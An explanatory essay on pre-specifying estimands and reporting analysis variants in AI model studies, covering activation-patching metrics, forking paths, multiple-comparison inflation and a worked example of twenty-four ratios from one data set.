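# Pre-specifying the estimand in studies of AI models, and reporting how results depend on the analysis

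## Estimands, analysis variants and forking paths

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study is meant to estimate, defined independently of any data set or method of calculation. Pre-specifying it means writing it down before anyone sees the results, as medical statisticians have done for years. The practice is relevant to research into AI models because that research often ends in a single number, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly or the share of a behaviour that one small part of a network accounts for. To get that number, researchers have to decide what to record from the model, how to average it and what to divide it by. They can usually defend several options for each decision, and these options do not all produce the same number.

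### Estimand, estimator and estimate

Suppose a commuter wants to know how long the bus takes to get her to work. Her estimand might be the mean door-to-door time over all weekday mornings this year. An estimator is a procedure that computes a value for the estimand from data, such as averaging the times of ten trips. The result, say 34 minutes, is the estimate. Timing more trips will usually bring the estimate closer to the estimand, but it won't tell her whether the mean is the right estimand. If she needs to be on time nine days out of ten, her estimand should be the 90th percentile, which even a very precise estimate of the mean doesn't give her.

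Suppose a developer wants to know how often a chat model refuses harmful requests. The estimand could be the proportion of harmful requests from real users that the model refuses at its default settings. The estimator could be the proportion of 500 test-set requests that the model refuses, as labelled by a second model. The estimate might be 92%. This can differ from the estimand because the sample is small or because the second model mislabels some replies. It can also differ because the test set contains requests that real users never send, and sampling more requests from the same test set doesn't fix that.

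The claim that a layer "represents refusal" can also refer to either of two estimands. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which uses refusal as its running example, defines an estimand as the quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations (the internal numbers each layer passes on), to predict whether the model will refuse. High accuracy shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer. Researchers can instead change the activations and measure the effect on the refusal rate. A probe can succeed where an intervention fails, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal.

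### The parts of an estimand

The standard checklist comes from drug trials. In November 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and industry agree on common rules for medicines, endorsed an addendum on estimands. The US Food and Drug Administration issued it as guidance under the title *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). Under this guidance, sponsors should start from the trial's objective, define the estimand, and only then choose an estimator. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adapts the scheme to machine learning. The table below compares the two versions, using an invented trial of a blood-pressure drug as the example.

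| Part in E9(R1) | Blood-pressure trial | Counterpart in Binette and Reiter |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with high blood pressure | Scope: the inputs or tasks the claim covers |
| Treatment and comparison | The drug against a placebo | No separate part; an earlier step names the model under evaluation |
| Variable | Change in blood pressure after twelve weeks | Metric: the score for each item |
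| Handling of intercurrent events | What to do about patients who start a second drug | Data acquisition and handling: missing labels, disagreement between annotators (a loose match) |
| Population-level summary | Difference between the group means | Aggregation: for example an arithmetic or geometric mean |

Intercurrent events are events after the start of treatment that change what a measurement means or, like death, prevent it from existing. The FDA guidance describes five strategies for handling them, each corresponding to a different clinical question. For the patients who start a second drug, a treatment-policy strategy uses their blood pressure as measured, including any effect of the second drug. A hypothetical strategy uses what the reading would have been had the second drug not been available. A composite strategy counts needing the second drug as a failure of the first. A while-on-treatment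 strategy uses only the readings from before the second drug was started, and a principal-stratum strategy restricts the population to patients who would not need a second drug under either treatment.

Language models produce something similar when they refuse, run out of time or return an answer that the scoring program cannot read. A model that answers 60 of 100 mathematics questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and refuses the other 20, scores 60% if refusals count as failures and 75% if the analyst drops them. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that the handling of refusals can change results substantially and is easy to tune afterwards. The FDA guidance gives a reason to be suspicious of dropping them, even though that looks neutral. Patients who have an event on one treatment are often not the patients who have it on the other, so comparing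 the remaining patients mixes the treatment's effect with differences between the patients. The same problem arises when two models refuse different questions, because each is then scored on a different set.

Binette and Reiter show that when a benchmark's scope is vague, its ranking of models can depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. The Format-Following benchmark tests whether a model can lay out its answer as instructed. It has 494 items, but the wider set of tasks they represent was not specified. Llama 2 7b succeeds on 88% of the easy questions and 36% of the hard ones, while Mistral 7b succeeds on 80% and 45%. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, Mistral leads 62.5% to 62%, but with 60% easy questions, Llama leads 67.2% to 66%. Neither ranking is correct until someone specifies which formatting tasks matter, and people whose tasks differ in difficulty from the benchmark's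 can pick the worse model.

In another of their cases, the estimand is clear but the estimator is biased. Two clustering models sort 400 photographs of 40 people by identity, and the estimand is the F-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) over all pairs of photographs. The true F-score is 0.87 for the better model and 0.73 for the worse one. An evaluator who can label only ten people's photographs computes the F-score on those. In 20,000 simulations of this approach, the worse model scored 0.90 on average and beat the better model 66% of the time. Precision is distorted because the small sample has 10 matching pairs for every 100 non-matching ones, while the full set has about 2.3.

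Binette and Reiter also insist that an estimand's definition should include how the data were handled. In a project on patent inventors, annotators built the "true" clusters by correcting the system's output, which biased the labels towards that output. They write that the team had estimated the gap between the system's predictions and a manually corrected version in which annotators fixed only the sufficiently obvious errors. They think the report should have stated that quantity as the estimand instead of mentioning bias as a caveat.

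### Logits, ablation and activation patching

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The logit difference is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, for instance $z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Rome}}$. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. A logit difference of 2 means the model gives "Paris" about 7.4 times the probability of "Rome", regardless of how much probability goes to other tokens.

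Researchers interfere with parts of a network to learn which ones produce an answer. In ablation, they replace an activation with a neutral value, such as zero or an average, and see how the output changes. In activation patching, the replacement comes from another input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes three runs, and *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, provides a pair of example prompts for them. The clean run uses "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and the researchers store the activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The patched run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but the researchers overwrite one activation with its stored value from the clean run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes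 the two prompts. The patching effect is the difference in output between the corrupted and patched runs.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two directions are not symmetric. Restoring a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether the clean activation was necessary. If two components each carry the information and either one is enough, restoring one recovers "Paris" but corrupting one changes nothing, so the same component appears important only in the first experiment.

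The same logic applies to circuits, the sets of components and connections that researchers think produce a behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit is necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when everything outside the circuit receives activations from a corrupted run. Circuit faithfulness is a score for how closely the isolated circuit reproduces the whole network's behaviour.

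Such a score can have a proper estimand, though papers seldom write one down. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines it as an expected score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. In symbols,

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; \iota \sim I}\,[\,s(x,\iota)\,]$$

where $x$ is an input, $\iota$ an intervention and $s$ a bounded score. Changing $D$, $I$ or $s$ changes the quantity. The choice of $s$ also carries an assumption that *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists under the name "metric sufficiency": the behavioural metric has to reflect the causal property that the researcher cares about.

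### Where an analysis forks

Even after researchers have settled the model, prompts and intervention, they can still choose different readouts, formulas, aggregation methods and exclusion rules.

The readout is what researchers record from the model for each input, such as a logit difference, a probability, or a pass or fail. The choice matters because probability is a nonlinear function of the logits. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" share all the probability between them. A patch that raises the logit difference from −6 to −2 lifts the probability of "Paris" from 0.2% to 12%, while an equal rise from −2 to 2 lifts it from 12% to 88%. On a probability plot, the second patch looks more than six times as important. Pass/fail readouts are coarser still. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) scores the same patches by the average fractional decrease in logit difference and by the share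 of predictions that flip, and argues for the first as its main measure. A patch that halved a positive logit difference on every prompt would score 50% on the first measure and zero on the second.

The formula, including its baseline and denominator, turns readouts into the reported quantity. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The patch recovers 4 of the 8 logits that separate the clean and corrupted runs, or 50%. Dividing the patched value by the clean value instead gives 20%. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers by quality, divides by the original difference between the preferred and the rejected answer, so 1.0 means that patching one component removes the preference entirely. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in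 the correct option's logit with the mean change over all four options, on the grounds that some components help the right answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones.

Aggregation combines the values for individual inputs into one number. If a patch recovers 1 logit of a 2-logit gap on one prompt and 9 logits of a 10-logit gap on another, the mean of the ratios is 70% and the ratio of the means is 83%. The mean of the ratios weights the prompts equally, whereas the ratio of the means gives more weight to the prompt with the larger gap.

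The exclusion rule determines which inputs count. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, reviewed roughly 30 psychology articles to see how researchers treated outlying reaction times. Some excluded responses faster than 100 milliseconds, while others set the cut-off at 150, 200 or 300. The cut-off for "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, and some researchers instead used a percentage or a number of standard deviations. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so each is easy to justify. Studies of AI models require similar choices, such as whether to drop malformed outputs, or prompts that the model gets wrong even without any intervention.

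An analysis variant, which statisticians call a "specification", is one complete combination of readout, aggregation, formula and exclusion rule. Some variants are different estimators of the same estimand. Others change the estimand, as switching from the mean to the median generally does. The FDA guidance reserves the term "sensitivity analysis" for analyses that target the same estimand under different assumptions. Disagreement among these analyses is a reason to doubt the estimate, but variants with different estimands may disagree only because the questions have different answers.

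### Researcher degrees of freedom and forking paths

Simmons and colleagues use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions that a study leaves open, such as whether to collect more data, which observations to drop, which conditions to compare and which control variables to include. To show the effect of this freedom, they had twenty undergraduates listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and then asked for their dates of birth. After adjusting for the age of the participants' fathers, they found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of .040. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect; psychologists conventionally accept anything below .05.) A song cannot change anyone's age, but Simmons and colleagues got this result with legitimate methods, which they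 reported truthfully but flexibly. In their simulations, such flexibility raised the false-positive rate far above the nominal 5%. They attributed the problem to ambiguity about the right choice and the wish to find something, rather than to malice.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a p-value can be invalid even if the researcher ran only one analysis. Let $y$ be the data, $\phi$ all the analysis choices and $T$ the test. A researcher who fixes the choices in advance reports $T(y;\phi)$. One who tries many analyses computes $T(y;\phi_j)$ for many different $\phi_j$ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken thought that the researchers they were criticising instead computed a single result, $T(y;\phi(y))$, in which the choices depended on the data. A p-value depends on what would have happened with other data, so the usual calculation no longer holds if other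 data would have led to another analysis.

Gelman and Loken's examples include two studies of the menstrual cycle from the same journal in the same year. Beall and Tracy, who studied the colour of women's shirts, compared days 6–14 with all other days. Durante and colleagues, who studied voting intentions, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the other days. Each team could give a reason for its choice. Gelman and Loken argue that if Beall and Tracy had seen many red shirts in the first days of the cycle, they could have used the narrower comparison, and it would have felt like the only correct one.

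The same problem can arise in a patching study. Suppose a researcher plots probabilities and sees no effect. She remembers that probabilities hide effects far from the threshold, so she switches to logit differences, where one component stands out. The switch is good practice, and she analyses logit differences only once. But if the probability plot had shown the component, she would have stopped there, so she had two ways to find it and will report only one. Choosing the analysis after seeing the data is enough to create this problem, even if the researcher is honest and runs only one formal test.

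Gelman later added, in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), that decisions about processing data create forking paths just as decisions about analysing them do. Gelman and Loken acknowledge that multiplicity would matter little with large real effects, large samples and precise measurement. In AI research, Vaccaro ran 2,430 specifications of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand, and got effects that ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Most of what she varied, including the model family and the system prompt, was part of the experiment rather than the analysis, so the spread does not measure the effect of analysis choices alone.

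The obvious remedy is preregistration, in which researchers make a dated record of the hypothesis, the estimand and the analysis before they see the results. Gelman and Loken recommended it where new data are easy to collect, as they often are with language models, but doubted that it suited most of their own work, in which the important hypotheses came from looking at the data. For those cases they advised analysing all the relevant comparisons. In a multiverse analysis, researchers apply that idea by running every defensible analysis variant and reporting all the results. A robustness panel is the table or figure that shows the headline estimate, on which the study's main claim rests, beside the estimates from the other variants.

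## How choosing among variants inflates a result

Suppose a researcher ablates one component of a language model and wants to know how much more this damages the model's arithmetic than its grammar. Her estimand is the ratio of the damage to arithmetic to the damage to grammar. She estimates it with several analysis variants and reports the largest ratio. Even if each variant is right on average, the reported ratio will be too high on average, because she picked the variant whose random error pushed the ratio up the most.

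The formulas below assume that all her variants estimate the same ratio, and so would agree if she had unlimited data. They don't cover disagreement between variants that measure different quantities, which would remain however much data she had.

### The chance of a false positive

A false positive is a significant result where there is no real effect. A test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of avoiding one. If two tests are independent, the chance that both avoid one is 0.95 × 0.95, and for $k$ independent tests it is $0.95^k$. The chance of at least one false positive, which statisticians call the familywise error rate, is therefore

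$$1 - 0.95^k$$

This comes to 40% for 10 tests and 71% for 24. These figures count false positives in both directions. A researcher who would report only a ratio above 1 has a 2.5% chance of a false positive on each test, and a 46% chance of at least one over 24 tests.

Analysis variants are rarely independent, because researchers usually apply them all to the same model outputs. If the sample happens to contain many prompts on which the component matters for arithmetic, most variants will give a high ratio. If the variants' errors were identical, either all 24 tests would give a false positive or none would, and the risk would be 5%, the same as for one test. If the errors are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.8, the risk for 24 tests is about 24%, which is far less than the 71% for independent tests but nearly five times the stated rate.

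The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 24 variants, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.002. This keeps the familywise error rate at or below 5% however the tests are correlated. But when they are strongly correlated, the correction is stricter than necessary, and researchers will miss more real effects.

### The size of the best estimate

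Many studies of AI models report a size, such as a ratio or a percentage, without testing it for significance. For these studies, the relevant question is how far the largest of $k$ errors lies above zero on average. Measure each error in standard errors, so that it follows a standard normal distribution with density $\phi$ and cumulative distribution $\Phi$. For the largest error to equal $x$, one of the $k$ errors has to equal $x$ and the other $k-1$ have to lie below it. The expected maximum is therefore

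$$e_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, k \, \phi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{k-1} \, dx$$

This is about 1.54 for 10 variants and 1.95 for 24. It grows slowly after that, to 2.51 for 100, so the first few alternatives cause most of the inflation.

To see what correlation does, suppose every pair of errors has the same correlation $r$. Each error then behaves like the sum of a part that all the variants share, $S$, and a part of its own, $U_i$:

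$$\varepsilon_i = \sqrt{r}\,S + \sqrt{1-r}\,U_i$$

$S$ and all the $U_i$ are independent standard normal variables. Choosing among the variants can't increase $S$, which is the same for all of them and has mean zero. The researcher gains only from picking the largest $U_i$, so the expected maximum is $\sqrt{1-r}\;e_k$.

Suppose the true ratio is 1, meaning that the ablation damages arithmetic and grammar equally. Suppose also that each variant has a standard error of 0.3 on the natural-log scale, where doubling and halving are errors of the same size. The best of 24 independent variants has an expected log error of 1.95 × 0.3, or about 0.58, which corresponds to a reported ratio of about 1.8. If the variants' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the expected log error falls to 0.447 × 1.95 × 0.3, or about 0.26, and the reported ratio to about 1.3. The table gives the same calculations for other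 numbers of variants.

| Variants | Chance of a false positive, independent | Chance of a false positive, r = 0.8 | Expected maximum error, independent | Reported ratio, independent | Reported ratio, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 0.56 | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 40% | 17% | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.23 |
| 24 | 71% | 24% | 1.95 | 1.79 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 99% | 36% | 2.51 | 2.12 | 1.40 |

A ratio of 1.8 would look convincing to anyone who saw only that variant, because with a standard error of 0.3, a single test becomes significant at a ratio of 1.80. The best of 24 independent variants has, on average, almost exactly that ratio.

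These numbers assume that the errors are normal on the log scale, the standard errors are equal, every pair of variants has the same correlation, and the researcher always reports the largest ratio. If some variants are noisier than others, the largest ratio will tend to come from a noisy one, which increases the inflation. If she sometimes chooses a variant for reasons unrelated to its result, the inflation is smaller. The ratios in the table are exponentials of the expected log error. The arithmetic mean of the reported ratios would be a little higher, because taking exponentials stretches large errors more than small ones.

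Choosing among variants exaggerates real effects in the same way that it produces apparent effects when the true ratio is 1. Errors add on the log scale, so they multiply the ratio. With 24 independent variants, a true ratio of 2 would appear to be about 3.6.

Collecting more data reduces the inflation but not the chance of a false positive. Four times as many independent prompts would halve the standard error to 0.15, and the best of 24 independent variants would give a ratio of about 1.34 instead of 1.79. The chance of at least one false positive would still be 71%, because the significance threshold shrinks along with the standard error. A study with a very large number of prompts can therefore easily find a "significant" ratio that is barely different from 1.

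### Four common freedoms in simulation

Researchers choose among analyses that are correlated in more complicated ways than the formula allows, so simulation is a useful check. Simmons and colleagues generated data with no real effect and counted how often at least one of a set of analyses was significant at the 5% level. Their basic design had two conditions with 20 observations each, and they drew 15,000 samples for each scenario. They studied four choices open to researchers, first separately and then together.

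| What the simulated researcher could do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Choose between two outcome measures, correlated at 0.5, or use their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per condition if the first test was not significant | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or for an interaction between gender and treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any pair of them, or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
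| Combine the first two freedoms | 14.4% |
| Combine the first three | 30.9% |
| Combine all four | 60.7% |

None of the freedoms in the table looks alarming on its own, and each resembles something a careful researcher might do. But a researcher who uses all four is more likely than not to find an effect that doesn't exist. A stricter threshold of 1% lowers the combined false-positive rate to 21.5%, which is still more than twenty times the nominal 1%.

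The first two rows also show that correlation between tests lowers the false-positive rate. The choice of outcome measure involves three tests, which would produce at least one false positive 14.3% of the time if they were independent. The simulated rate is 9.5%, because the two measures are correlated and the third is their average. In the second row, the two tests share 20 of the final 30 observations per condition, so their correlation is about 0.82. The formula for two tests with a correlation of 0.8 gives a rate of about 8%, close to the simulated 7.7%.

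Checking the results more often raises the false positive rate further. In another simulation, Simmons and colleagues started with 10 observations per condition, tested after every additional one, and stopped at significance or at 50 observations. This produced a false positive 22% of the time. They cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted having used interim results to decide when to stop collecting data. Researchers studying language models may be tempted to run another batch of prompts after seeing the results, since doing so may take only a few minutes.

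These simulations give the error rate for a researcher who tries everything on a fixed list and reports any success, not the share of published findings that are false. Many researchers do less than that, but Simmons and colleagues thought their estimates might still be conservative because they had left out three choices: whether to exclude participants or trials, whether to use more than two outcome measures, and whether to treat early data as a pilot study.

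### One test with two possible paths

The researchers in these simulations run several tests, but forking paths can raise the error rate just as much for a researcher who runs only one. We can calculate this effect using a hypothetical example from Gelman and Loken. A researcher gives Democrats and Republicans a short mathematics test, worded in terms of either health care or the military. She expects members of each party to do better in the context they care about. Gelman and Loken note that she could explain an effect found only among men by arguing that men are more ideological, or an effect found only among women by arguing that women are more sensitive to context.

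Suppose the effect doesn't exist in either group. The researcher looks at the averages, then runs one test, on the group with the larger difference in either direction.

```
Which group shows the larger difference?
|
|-- Men (50% of samples)
|      `-- Test the men only:    9.75% significant
|
`-- Women (50% of samples)
       `-- Test the women only:  9.75% significant

Group fixed before seeing the data:  5% significant
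```

She tests the men only in samples where their difference is larger than the women's, and large chance differences among the men are more common in those samples. Her test is significant whenever the larger of the two differences passes the threshold, which is exactly when at least one of two separate tests would have been significant. Her error rate is therefore 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if she had run both tests and reported the better one, even though she ran only one.

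A choice between analyses does not inflate the error rate if it does not depend on the result. If she had tossed a coin to choose between men and women, each analysis would have had a 5% error rate, and so would the whole procedure.

In real studies, analysis choices are often sensible even when they are related to the result. Gelman and Loken discuss a study by Petersen and colleagues, who reported that the link between men's upper-body strength and their views on redistributing wealth depended on their socioeconomic status. Among the American participants, this effect was not significant on the original scale of attitudes. It became significant after Petersen and colleagues removed two items that they considered unreliable in the United States. Removing unreliable items is reasonable, but they might not have removed them if the full scale had already given a significant result.

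There is also a respectable argument for choosing the variant with the clearest effect, since the measure that gives a significant result may well be the least noisy of several plausible ones. Gelman and Loken cite Humphreys and colleagues, who accept that this reasoning may be correct but say it is a mistake to draw conclusions from that measure alone. If a researcher chooses a readout, such as logit differences over probabilities, because of the size of the effect it shows, that size isn't unbiased evidence of the effect.

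Fixing the hypothesis in advance doesn't remove the freedom to choose among analyses either, because one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones. When critics said that Daryl Bem's experiments on extrasensory perception had left him free to search for an effect, he and his co-authors replied that he had specified the main hypothesis beforehand, which was that students would predict the position of erotic pictures better than chance. Gelman and Loken had no reason to doubt this, but they pointed out that results significantly worse than chance would also have fitted the theory, since arousal could have interfered with the students' precognition.

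### The conditional-inference objection

Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, argues that a researcher doesn't have to correct for analyses she never ran. In his example, a researcher adds a control variable because it correlates with the outcome in her sample. If repeating her study means following the same rule, including the variable only when the correlation appears, Rubin agrees that there are two possible tests and that she should halve her significance threshold. But if it means repeating the test she actually ran, always with the control variable, her p-value describes a single fixed test and needs no correction. Rubin calls this conditional inference. His objection to correcting is part of a wider criticism of preregistration, but it can be judged separately.

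Rubin also distinguishes claims about individual hypotheses from claims about joint ones. Suppose a researcher tests twenty colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and finds one only for green, with a p-value of .023. Rubin thinks she can claim a link for green jelly beans at the ordinary 5% threshold, even if she conceals the other tests. If she claims that jelly beans of any colour are linked to acne, all twenty tests are relevant to it, and the threshold for each test should fall to .0025.

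He has since applied this reasoning to openly selective analysis. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, imagines a researcher who gets a p-value of .061, removes an outlier, gets .032 and reports only the second result. On the usual view, her error rate is 9.8%, the figure for two independent tests. The true figure is probably lower, since the two tests share all but one participant. Rubin says it is 5%, because her published claim concerns only the test without the outlier. He argues that, similarly, if someone tests 20 athletes for drugs and reports only a positive result, the test is no less accurate for the athlete who tested positive.

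Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, counts the search for a result as part of the test. If a procedure often turns up an impressive result by chance, she argues, finding one is weak evidence, whatever the p-value of the selected analysis. Rubin replies that this confuses the error rate of the whole search with the error rate of one test. He adds that a researcher who keeps running analyses until one is significant would run a different number on each new data set, so the $k$ in the formula is unknown.

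The phrase "conditional on the analysis performed" can also have a stricter meaning. Bi, Markovic and colleagues (2017), in *Inferactive data analysis*, agree that an analyst may choose a test after looking at the data, but they require her to take into account what she saw. If $T$ is her data, $s$ the test statistic she chose, and $q$ the result of her first look $Q$, her p-value should be

$$p = P_0\big(s(T') \geq s(T) \;\big|\; Q(T') = q\big)$$

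where $T'$ stands for data generated with no real effect. She compares her result only with imaginary data sets that would have looked the same to her at the first step. In the mathematics-test example, suppose the men show the larger difference, 2.1 standard errors from zero. The ordinary p-value is .036. Among null data sets in which the men's difference is the larger one, a result at least that extreme occurs 7% of the time, so the p-value becomes .07. This calculation uses only the path she took, yet it makes the correction that Rubin says she can avoid.

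Both sides appeal to David Cox, who in 1958 described a measurement drawn from one of two normal distributions with the same mean but different variances. The statistician in his example knows which distribution was used, and Cox argued that she should ignore the other. Bi and colleagues point out that Cox's statistician is told this, whereas their analyst got her information by examining the data. Cox's case is like the coin toss between men and women. His argument supports Rubin when the choice of path is unrelated to the result, but it doesn't justify an ordinary p-value when the researcher chose the path because the result looked promising.

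Rubin is right that an error rate has no meaning until someone specifies what is being repeated. His 5% correctly describes how often a particular test would mislead researchers if they ran it unchanged on new data. He is also right that a researcher who tests twenty unrelated hypotheses and makes a separate claim about each doesn't need to correct for a joint claim that nobody is making. The familywise formula also requires a definite list of variants, which a researcher who improvises can't supply.

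But most readers want to know how often a researcher who works this way would report an effect that doesn't exist. Rubin's definition doesn't change that frequency, which is still 9.75% in the mathematics-test example and 71% for the best of 24 independent variants. It only changes which quantity is called the "error rate". The distinction between individual and joint claims doesn't help much either. When all the variants estimate the same ratio, researchers normally want to claim that the ratio is above 1, not just that it is above 1 when one particular outlier is excluded. Every variant bears on that broader claim.

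The objection doesn't defend selective reporting either, and Rubin doesn't claim that it does. His 2020 paper compares biased reporting to a woman who takes 100 pregnancy tests and mentions only the positive one. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (Rubin, 2023) attributes the harm from such practices to researchers misinterpreting their results. It calls this theoretical error, which a significance level was never meant to measure. In 2026 he accepted that hidden null results can bias a study's broader conclusion if they are relevant to it and count as evidence that the effect is absent. Null results from variants with the same estimand are clearly relevant, but they count as evidence of absence only if the study was large enough to detect the effect.

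His argument also addresses only error rates, not the size of the estimate. If the true ratio is 1 and a paper reports only the best of 24 independent variants, the reported ratio will be about 1.8 on average, whichever definition of the error rate readers accept. Both definitions give an error rate of 5% if the researcher runs her chosen variant unchanged on fresh prompts, and the new estimate is no longer inflated by the luck that led her to choose that variant.

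## A worked calculation: twenty-four ratios from one data set

The formulas in the previous section assume that every variant estimates the same quantity. Results can also differ because the variants estimate different quantities, and four invented prompts are enough to show how large those differences can be.

Suppose a researcher patches one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and wants to know how much of the model's preference for the correct answer this restores. She records the logit difference in all three runs. She then has two readouts to choose from. She can use the logit difference $d$ itself, or convert it to a two-way probability, which is the probability of the correct token if the model could only choose between the two:

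$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

She can also use either of the two formulas described earlier, the patched value divided by the clean value ("patched/clean") or the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes ("gap recovered"):

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Researchers use both. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that the faithfulness score for the best-studied circuit in the language model GPT-2 was the circuit's logit difference divided by the whole model's. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) instead reports the gap recovered for 160 pairs of prompts.

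The table gives the invented logit differences and the four ratios for each prompt.

| Prompt | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Logit, patched/clean | Logit, gap recovered | Probability, patched/clean | Probability, gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| B | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
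| D | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 1.39 | 9.25 |

On prompt D, the model barely prefers the correct answer even in the clean run, but prefers it much more strongly after the patch.

To get one number for all four prompts, the researcher can divide the mean numerator by the mean denominator (the ratio of means), average the four ratios (the mean of ratios), or take their median. These three options bring the total to twelve results.

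| Readout and formula | Ratio of means | Mean of ratios | Median of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, patched/clean | 0.66 | 2.90 | 0.63 |
| Logit difference, gap recovered | 0.74 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Probability, patched/clean | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Probability, gap recovered | 0.90 | 2.92 | 0.87 |

She might also exclude prompts with a clean logit difference below 1, because the model has hardly any preference there to explain. This rule removes D and gives twelve more results.

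| Readout and formula, without D | Ratio of means | Mean of ratios | Median of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, patched/clean | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Logit difference, gap recovered | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Probability, patched/clean | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Probability, gap recovered | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The twenty-four results range from 0.50 to 3.00. From the same four prompts, she could report that the activation restores half of the model's preference, nearly all of it, or 300% of it.

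### Near-zero denominators

The three results close to 3 all come from prompt D, where the patch adds 1 logit and the gap is only 0.1. If D's clean logit difference were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the mean of ratios for the gap recovered would rise from 3.00 to 5.50. If it were −0.1, the mean would be −2.00. In both cases, the ratio of means would stay between 0.74 and 0.76.

The ratio of means is stable because it is also an average of the individual ratios, but a weighted one. If $y_i$ is the numerator for prompt $i$ and $x_i$ the denominator,

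$$\frac{\sum_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{y_i}{x_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}$$

Prompt D supplies 0.1 of the 12.1 logits in the total gap, so its weight is 0.8%. In the mean of ratios its weight is 25%. The two averages differ by an amount that depends on the covariance between each prompt's ratio $r_i = y_i/x_i$ and its denominator:

$$\frac{\bar{y}}{\bar{x}} = \bar{r} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,x)}{\bar{x}}$$

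The two averages agree if the ratio is uncorrelated with its denominator. Without D, every prompt has a gap of 4 logits, so both averages are 0.67. D has the smallest gap and the largest ratio, so including it makes the covariance between gap and ratio strongly negative. Miller and colleagues found the same effect of averaging order in a real circuit.

Converting to probabilities doesn't solve the problem. D's gap becomes 0.025 and its ratio is still 9.25. With probabilities, only the patched/clean formula avoids the problem, because it divides by D's clean probability of 0.52, which is far from zero.

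The exclusion rule works here, but it would not always keep small denominators out of the gap-recovered formula. A prompt with a clean logit difference of 3 and a corrupted one of 2.9 would pass, and its denominator would also be 0.1. A researcher who uses that formula should set a minimum for the gap itself.

Several recent papers deal with small denominators in other ways that also change what is measured. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) plots one of its control experiments in logits instead of percentages, because the clean and corrupted values are almost identical and any fluctuation would look enormous as a percentage. For the four invented prompts, the patch raises the logit difference by 2.25 on average. This average doesn't depend on the order of averaging, since the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, but it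 doesn't measure what share of the effect the patch restores.

*Query Circuits* (2025) limits each prompt's score to between 0 and 1. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model exactly, and 0 if it misses in either direction by at least the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. With the patched run in place of the circuit, the average over the four prompts is 0.50. D scores 0, the lowest possible score, although its ratio of 10 is by far the highest of the four in the ordinary mean of ratios.

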